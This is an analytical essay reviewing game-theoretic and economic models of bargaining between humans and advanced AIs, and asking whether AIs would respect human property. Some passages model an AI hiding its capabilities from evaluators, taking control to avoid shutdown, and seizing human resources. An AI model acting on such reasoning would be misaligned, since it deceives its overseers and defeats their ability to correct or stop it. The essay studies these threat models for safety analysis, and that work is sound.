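In one example, humans stopped development wastefully in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI didn't care about them. The figure rose to 86 per cent when $\alpha$, which measures how much the AI cares about humans, was 0.8, because moderate care gave humans a better deal at the start and so more to lose. It fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and was zero from 0.998 upwards.

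To decide well, humans would need to know how capable the AI is. But if they will stop any AI they know is highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to seem weaker. In Mohseni's model, it hides its ability if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing times the chance that evaluators miss the deception. If evaluators catch 70 per cent of such attempts, hiding is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than 30 per cent of the value of continuing by doing so. Well-meaning AIs that want to continue would hide too, so concealment wouldn't show which AIs were dangerous.

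Leverage might also belong to only a few people. If the AI can get the same help from several groups, they will undercut each other until each gets only its fallback. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until $\theta$ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. Everyone else needs an AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.81 to do so, even when $\theta$ is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

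### The most that humans could demand

In the war models, the weak side could get at most its own chance of winning plus what the strong side would lose by fighting. To keep the peace, an AI that no longer needs humans and is sure to win would therefore give up at most what it would lose by fighting.

An example in *Agenda*, a plan for research on trading with partly misaligned AIs, shows how small humans' share of a deal could be. An AI that could almost certainly take over would rather not risk losing, so it offers humans 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe. For humans, this would be far better than a fight they would almost certainly lose.

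How bad that offer is depends on what the two sides are dividing. A thousandth of the reachable universe contains millions of galaxies, while a thousandth of the Earth's land is about the size of Bangladesh. Humans need land on Earth now, which is also when an expanding AI would have the most use for it, because whatever it builds first helps it build the rest. The AI might promise humans distant galaxies instead, but they would have no way to enforce the promise.

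Humans could try to raise the cap by threatening more damage. But $\gamma$ measures the damage relative to everything the AI could produce, and temporary damage does little to deter a patient opponent, as in Powell's model. The AI would also have good reason to make itself harder to damage.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, removes the bargain altogether. An AI earns a reward $r$ in each round until humans shut it down, which they do with probability $h$ per round. It can instead take control at once. This always works, but it costs $C$ and that round's reward. With discount factor $\delta$, a takeover pays if

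$$C < \frac{\delta r}{1-\delta} - \frac{r}{1-\delta(1-h)}.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per round, the AI would give up almost 49 rounds of reward to take control. At 0.1 per cent, it would give up only about 8. If humans never shut it down, taking control is worse for the AI than doing nothing, even if $C$ is zero.

Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting, since humans who expect a takeover will try to shut the AI down first. But the AI in this model wants control only because it fears being shut down. If humans could make a binding promise not to shut it down, both sides would prefer that to a takeover. The model leaves out such promises. It also leaves out resources, and an AI that wanted what humans own would still have a reason to attack after receiving the promise.

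### Would humans be cheap to keep?

A common reply is that economic growth will make humans cheap to support. In a version that Mohseni attributes to Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm people who want only material comfort.

Mohseni's formulas can show when this reply works. Let $K = \gamma\kappa$ be the amount of the AI's output that humans can destroy. Since $x_h = 1/s$, the condition $\gamma > x_h$ at full independence becomes

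$$K > \frac{\kappa}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is what the AI could have produced with the resources humans need. The same term, $\kappa x_h$, appears in the formula for the minimum $\alpha$, so it also determines how much the AI has to care. If it stays small, a modest threat or a little care is enough for the AI to leave humans their share. For example, if doing so reduced the AI's output by only 0.01, the minimum $\alpha$ would be less than 0.02.

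The reply works if humans learn to live well on fewer resources as fast as the AI finds better uses for those resources. It isn't enough for humans to be a small part of a large economy. Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take more than 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of it. Technology could greatly reduce the land needed for food, but people will always need some land and energy.

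The AI also needs a reason to spare humans, even if doing so would take few of its resources. If it neither needs humans nor cares about them, and they cannot hurt it, it gains a little by taking whatever they have left. Mohseni mentions that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The country meanwhile grew much richer, so keeping horses took a shrinking share of its income, but people kept far fewer because they had little use for them.

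Humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, and growth doesn't reduce how much the AI gives up by letting them. Suppose they give control half the weight in their welfare and would use it to correct the AI half the time. In Mohseni's model, an AI that would otherwise fully achieve its goal needs an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5 to let them keep control. The more reliably humans correct the AI, the higher $\alpha$ has to be.

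### An AI that wants nothing humans have

An AI that doesn't need humans might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get all it wants without taking anything from them. Humans would then lose nothing if talks failed, and they could live as they did before AI. This is the strongest form of the status quo point, since it protects the old boundaries without any agreement.

Whether humans can fall back on what they had before AI depends on whether the AI has a use for the land, energy or materials they hold. An AI with insatiable goals would want them. Even without violence, it could buy so much land and energy that people could no longer afford what they need. Owners who sold would do well, but people with little to sell would be worse off, and the fallback for humans as a whole could drop below what they had before AI.

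### An AI that still wants what humans produce

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that humans cannot punish and that gives no weight to their welfare, but that still wants what they produce. Thompson argues that such an AI would often take less than everything.

If humans can move to the territory of a rival AI, each AI has to limit what it takes or lose its producers. If one AI rules everyone, it still has an interest in their future output. Suppose that it can seize everything now, which is worth $S$, after which discouraged people produce so little that it can take only $s$ per round. Or it can tax them and get $T$ every round. It prefers the tax if

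$$\delta \ge \frac{S - T}{S - s}.$$

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 60 and $s$ is 10, the AI chooses the tax whenever its discount factor is at least 0.44. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, because it has no natural lifespan. On this argument, designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, a short-sighted AI is safer. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, it would not take control even if it lost nothing by doing so.

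Thompson's hardest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from humans. Humans can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, because the AI can't take goods that haven't been made. If the AI wants them to produce more, it has to pay in advance. In an example where trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 8, it will pay in advance if it values later delivery at 80 per cent or more of immediate delivery. But an AI that could force people to work wouldn't need to pay them.

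These restraints protect production but not property or freedom. The AI sets the tax. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves humans and keeps them healthy so that they work better. Thompson suggests paying a self-sufficient AI to do less harm when its activities hurt humans as a side effect, but it isn't clear what humans could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

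The larger problem is the assumption that output falls when the AI takes everything. If machines could use the same land, the AI might get 80 units per round from it without humans, more than the 60 it would get by taxing them. It would then prefer to seize the land however patient it was, and more patience would make seizure more attractive. The United States was in a similar position with Native nations, since it wanted their land much more than their labour.

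## Whether many AIs would keep human property rights

In the models with one AI, little protects humans' land and savings once machines can do all the work. This might be different with many AIs, because they would need rules for dealing with one another. Several writers argue that the AIs would keep existing property rules. Humans would then keep what they own, even if they could neither defend it nor offer anything in return.

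### The fear of being next

The fullest version of this argument is Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. The proposal is to let AIs with lasting goals of their own earn wages, own property and make contracts. They would work, invest and trade with each other, and would probably come to own most of the economy.

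An economy of many AIs needs a rule about who owns what. Many rules might work, but AIs that develop under human law already share one, and each expects the others to follow it. Assadi therefore treats the security of property as a focal point. Critch would also look for a convention of this kind where no physical barrier protects a boundary. If some AIs took everything humans own, the others would learn that ownership doesn't protect the weak, and each would have reason to fear being next. Even an AI that nobody attacked would be worse off, because others would work and invest less if they feared losing the proceeds.

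The main example is Alaska, which has roughly a trillion dollars of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of sympathy for Alaskans, but mainly because a seizure would damage everyone's trust in property.

Soviet Russia provides some evidence of how large that damage can be. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. A civil war caused some of this. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the factories and farms.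 Taking property from humans who only collected rent would do less direct damage to production, because they would not be running anything.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that the AIs could cut out everyone who contributes nothing. Assadi answered that AIs become obsolete too. An older AI may still earn wages today, but once newer models can do its job better, it will live on its savings, as humans would. It therefore has a reason to oppose any rule that lets others take property from those who no longer work.

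The newest AIs have less to fear, but Assadi thinks they might still refrain from seizing human property, because weaker AIs that saw what happened to humans could refuse to work for the old wages or destroy their own computers rather than hand them over. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could run copies of themselves on the weaker ones' hardware, so they might want to seize it too. Assadi replied that small, cheap models would always suit some repetitive jobs, and the strong AIs would only have to build more of them.

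#### Earlier versions

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. People choosing a country to retire to care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether the law there will protect their savings. Hanson argues that humans will be in much the same position once robots are vastly more capable than people. He expects people to be safe if the robots use the same law among themselves as with humans. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he later proposed strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which our descendants would hesitate to break for fear of weakening all the other contracts their society relied on.

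In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett also expects AIs to develop norms against harming less capable agents, because each of them may one day be less capable than its successors. He adds that compromise usually works better than violence. An AI that wanted only paperclips, and was about as capable as a human, could earn money and buy them, whereas stealing would risk getting it shut down. As humans lost influence, getting rid of them would become easier, but AIs would also have less reason to do it.

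The prospect of losses from war does not by itself protect present holdings. In Fearon's model, a strong side that expects 93 units from a war will compromise, but only for 93 units or more. Steven Byrnes made this point in reply to Barnett, arguing that the bargain that avoids a war could amount to extortion. As humans grew weaker, the AIs' offer would get worse, until it was a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Barnett answered that even bargains made under such threats would probably leave humans better off than the no-interaction baseline, in which AIs never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. Mohseni's model shows how this claim can fail when AIs have a better use for the resources that humans live on. For humans to keep what they now hold, Barnett's argument needs the norm of respecting property rights as well as the prospect of losses from war.

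### Gains from trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

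A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one trading computing time for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, a side has earned more than 5,000, so a long peaceful relationship is worth more than a surprise attack.

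This calculation counts distant trades as fully as early ones. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the whole series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade every day can meet this condition while discounting the future by up to about 20 per cent a year, but it is much harder to meet if they trade once a month. Peace also depends on trust. Contracts make it possible but do not guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

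The argument also needs humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that human labour could stay valuable for a long time, perhaps through comparative advantage. They accept that if this labour lost all its value, AIs would again do best to seize what humans own. Humans could still sell land and other resources, but only until these ran out. Assadi assumes from the start that human labour may be worthless, and relies instead on the AIs' fear of each other.

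### An illustration with ten AIs

Suppose, for illustration, that humans own 30 units and ten equally strong AIs own 7 each. If the AIs seize the humans' units and share them equally, each gains 3. Suppose the seizure also sets a precedent that creates a risk $r$ that an AI will later lose the 7 units it started with. An AI that cares about its average result refrains only if $7r > 3$, so the risk has to be greater than 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent, which is a high risk for a single precedent to create.

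If the AIs share equally, their number doesn't affect the threshold, which is the total that humans own divided by the total that AIs own. If the AIs' holdings grow a hundredfold while humans still have 30 units, each AI owns 700 units and the threshold drops to 3 in 700. That is below 1 in 200, so a slight worry would be enough to keep the AIs from taking human property.

| | Humans own | Each AI owns | Risk of later loss that deters a seizure |
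|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 7 | Above 43% |
| AI holdings grow a hundredfold | 30 | 700 | Above 0.4% |
| The same, and human land becomes ten times as valuable | 300 | 700 | Above 4% |
| Human and AI holdings both grow a hundredfold | 3,000 | 700 | Above 43% |

So the argument is strongest when humans own a tiny share of total wealth. If their investments grew as fast as the AIs' wealth, taking their property would be as tempting as before. Land is a particular problem because hundredfold economic growth would probably raise the price of the land and energy that humans held.

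The calculation also leaves out what an AI could gain from later seizures. Suppose the AIs take the humans' share, so that each has 10 units, and then six of them seize the other four's 40 units and split them equally. An AI that doesn't know which group it will be in has a 40 per cent chance of ending with nothing and a 60 per cent chance of ending with about 16.7 units. Its average is still 10, compared with the 7 it started with. The risk of losing its own share later deters this AI only if it dislikes risk, expects to be on the losing side, or expects the seizures to destroy wealth.

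Assadi's ageing AIs do expect to be on the losing side. For the others, the amount of wealth the seizures would destroy matters most. In the illustration, the seizures would have to destroy 30 per cent of all wealth before an average AI did better by leaving humans alone. After the hundredfold growth, that threshold falls to less than half a per cent. A strike by weaker AIs, or a modest fall in investment, could easily cause a loss that large. Assadi's argument is therefore fairly strong if AIs are very rich, depend on one another, and would lose confidence after a seizure from humans.

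### The line between humans and AIs

The AIs might not lose confidence at all, because the rule "only AIs can own property" is about as clear as the existing one. If every AI expected the seizures to stop with human property, the risk $r$ would be close to zero, and even a threshold of 1 in 200 would not deter any of them.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which mostly defends Hanson's position, sees this as the main danger. It argues that law works because a large majority stands ready to side with anyone who is attacked. To break the law safely, a group has to win over a new majority, and everyone it approaches might report it. An obvious dividing line makes winning them over much easier, because each member of the majority can guess which side the others will take without asking. It also makes the victims look like a special case, so nobody else has much reason to expect the same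 treatment.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction, just as a farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking his hens' eggs. All of the AIs would gain by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions. We couldn't say when that arrangement would end, but we wouldn't expect it to last. Mohseni likewise objects that law needs an enforcer, and in a world run by AIs the enforcers would be AIs.

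Assadi replies that most of the world's many natural dividing lines never lead to war. Future conflicts might set one mixed group of humans and AIs against another. The line between humans and AIs would be most dangerous if humans kept AIs as property, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. After Haiti's revolution, for example, its ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Giving AIs the same legal rights as humans would remove that grievance. Hanson similarly advises making the distinction between "them" and "us" less salient, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* expresses the hope that a wide range of robots and human–machine combinations would blur it.

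These measures would help, but an AI could still easily find out which owners were human. Shared ownership might protect human property better. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, seizing the humans' shares would mean cancelling some of a company's shares while honouring the rest, and lenders might reasonably wonder which claims would be cancelled next.

Taking one group's property has sometimes damaged trust beyond that group and sometimes not. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants descended from converted Jews. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general, because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. This wider damage is consistent with Assadi's argument, but it didn't stop the Inquisition, which kept what it seized. In the United States, settlers went on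 trusting their own land titles while the government dispossessed Native nations.

### Animals and conquered peoples

Humans have never respected the property of animals, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the dodo as an example. They add that until fairly recently people often didn't respect the property of other human cultures either.

Assadi thinks the comparison with animals overlooks that we don't trade with them because we can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us, in an example from the researcher Katja Grace, but nobody can explain the offer to them. AIs will be able to talk to humans. The two sides also don't have to be equally sophisticated. A man selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about how Amazon is organised, and Amazon still doesn't take his cart. However, he lives under a government that Amazon doesn't control.

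Filan raised a harder case in the AXRP interview. If the fear of being next restrained the strong, people who expect powerful AIs might stop killing pigs to set a good example, but as far as Filan can tell, most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answered that few humans have ever thought about such a precedent, whereas every AI will know that stronger AIs are coming. Assadi added that animals don't follow any rule against killing, so humans who kill them aren't breaking a shared arrangement. The first answer doesn't cover people who work on AI risk, because they have thought about the precedent. The second is better, but it requires humans to follow the rules too. Assadi is not at all optimistic about a world in which humans carry out many terrorist attacks on AIs.

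Assadi points out that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. According to a story Assadi told on AXRP, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would pay better. In all these cases the conquered people were useful. The Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to govern, and Chinese farmers produced the taxes. These cases are good evidence for Thompson's argument, but little evidence about what happens to people who have nothing to offer except a claim to their land.

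The Cherokee are a closer match. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and to sell the rest under some pressure. The Cherokee took up modern farming and adopted a system of government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration removed them. Assadi regards the removal as a mistake, driven by racism and weak policing, that harmed the United States by giving other nations less reason to trust its promises. That may be right, but the Cherokee lost their land even though they had treaties and had gone a long way towards joining the stronger side's system.

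Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that benefited the side carrying it out is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the inhabitants and removed most of the survivors. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system or authority to negotiate with. AIs that had worked under human law for decades would start from a different position, although the gap in ability could eventually grow just as large.

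Even Jefferson's plan would have moved the boundary a long way. Assadi considers the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. If AIs dealt with humans on similar terms, property law would survive and humans would keep a tenth of their land, enough to live on comfortably. Human governments already tax, force sales and change the law without destroying confidence in property, so a rule against these would be much harder to sustain than a rule against taking everything.

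### When the argument fails

If AIs could trust each other completely, they would not need property rights to keep the peace. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might reach such trust by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly building a new AI to represent them all. Humans couldn't take part because they couldn't tell an honest design from a trick.

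Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but doubts that their coordination problems will disappear, because rational parties still hide information and struggle to bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. As long as AIs judge each other by past behaviour, seizing human property will damage trust between them. This is a good reply to the idea that AIs would cooperate perfectly, but it is weaker against Byrnes's suggestion that they need to agree only once, on a seizure that benefits them all.

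Imperfect coordination among the AIs is also a danger. Filan imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to take human property, where the first success would make further attempts more attractive. With 200 such AIs, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that the other AIs might police the offenders, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land.

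Assadi concedes that the argument fails if one AI dominates. That AI would have no partners to frighten and would not need an economy it could replace. Thousands of copies working towards the same goal would count as one AI here. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is plausible but hard to predict.

Assadi considers a software explosion unlikely, based on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of AI that improves its own software. In the model, progress accelerates if software efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, and fizzles out if it less than doubles. Assadi thought recent AI research was about equally likely to fall in either case. But during a rapid acceleration there would be no time to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to produce all their own data, so around the start of 2026 Assadi put the chance of an explosion at only 5 to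 10 per cent. If there is no explosion, Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because their abilities are so uneven. At the time, they could solve contest programming problems better than most professionals but struggled to book flights. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this unevenness is now a weaker reason to expect a gradual change.

On AXRP, Assadi extended the concession to a well-coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer depended on it. Assadi also thought that a single AI that grew slowly, or twenty that all grew very fast, would be more dangerous than a gradual spread of many kinds of AI, and that property rights would not restrain AIs that hated humans. Assadi guessed that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that without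 them.
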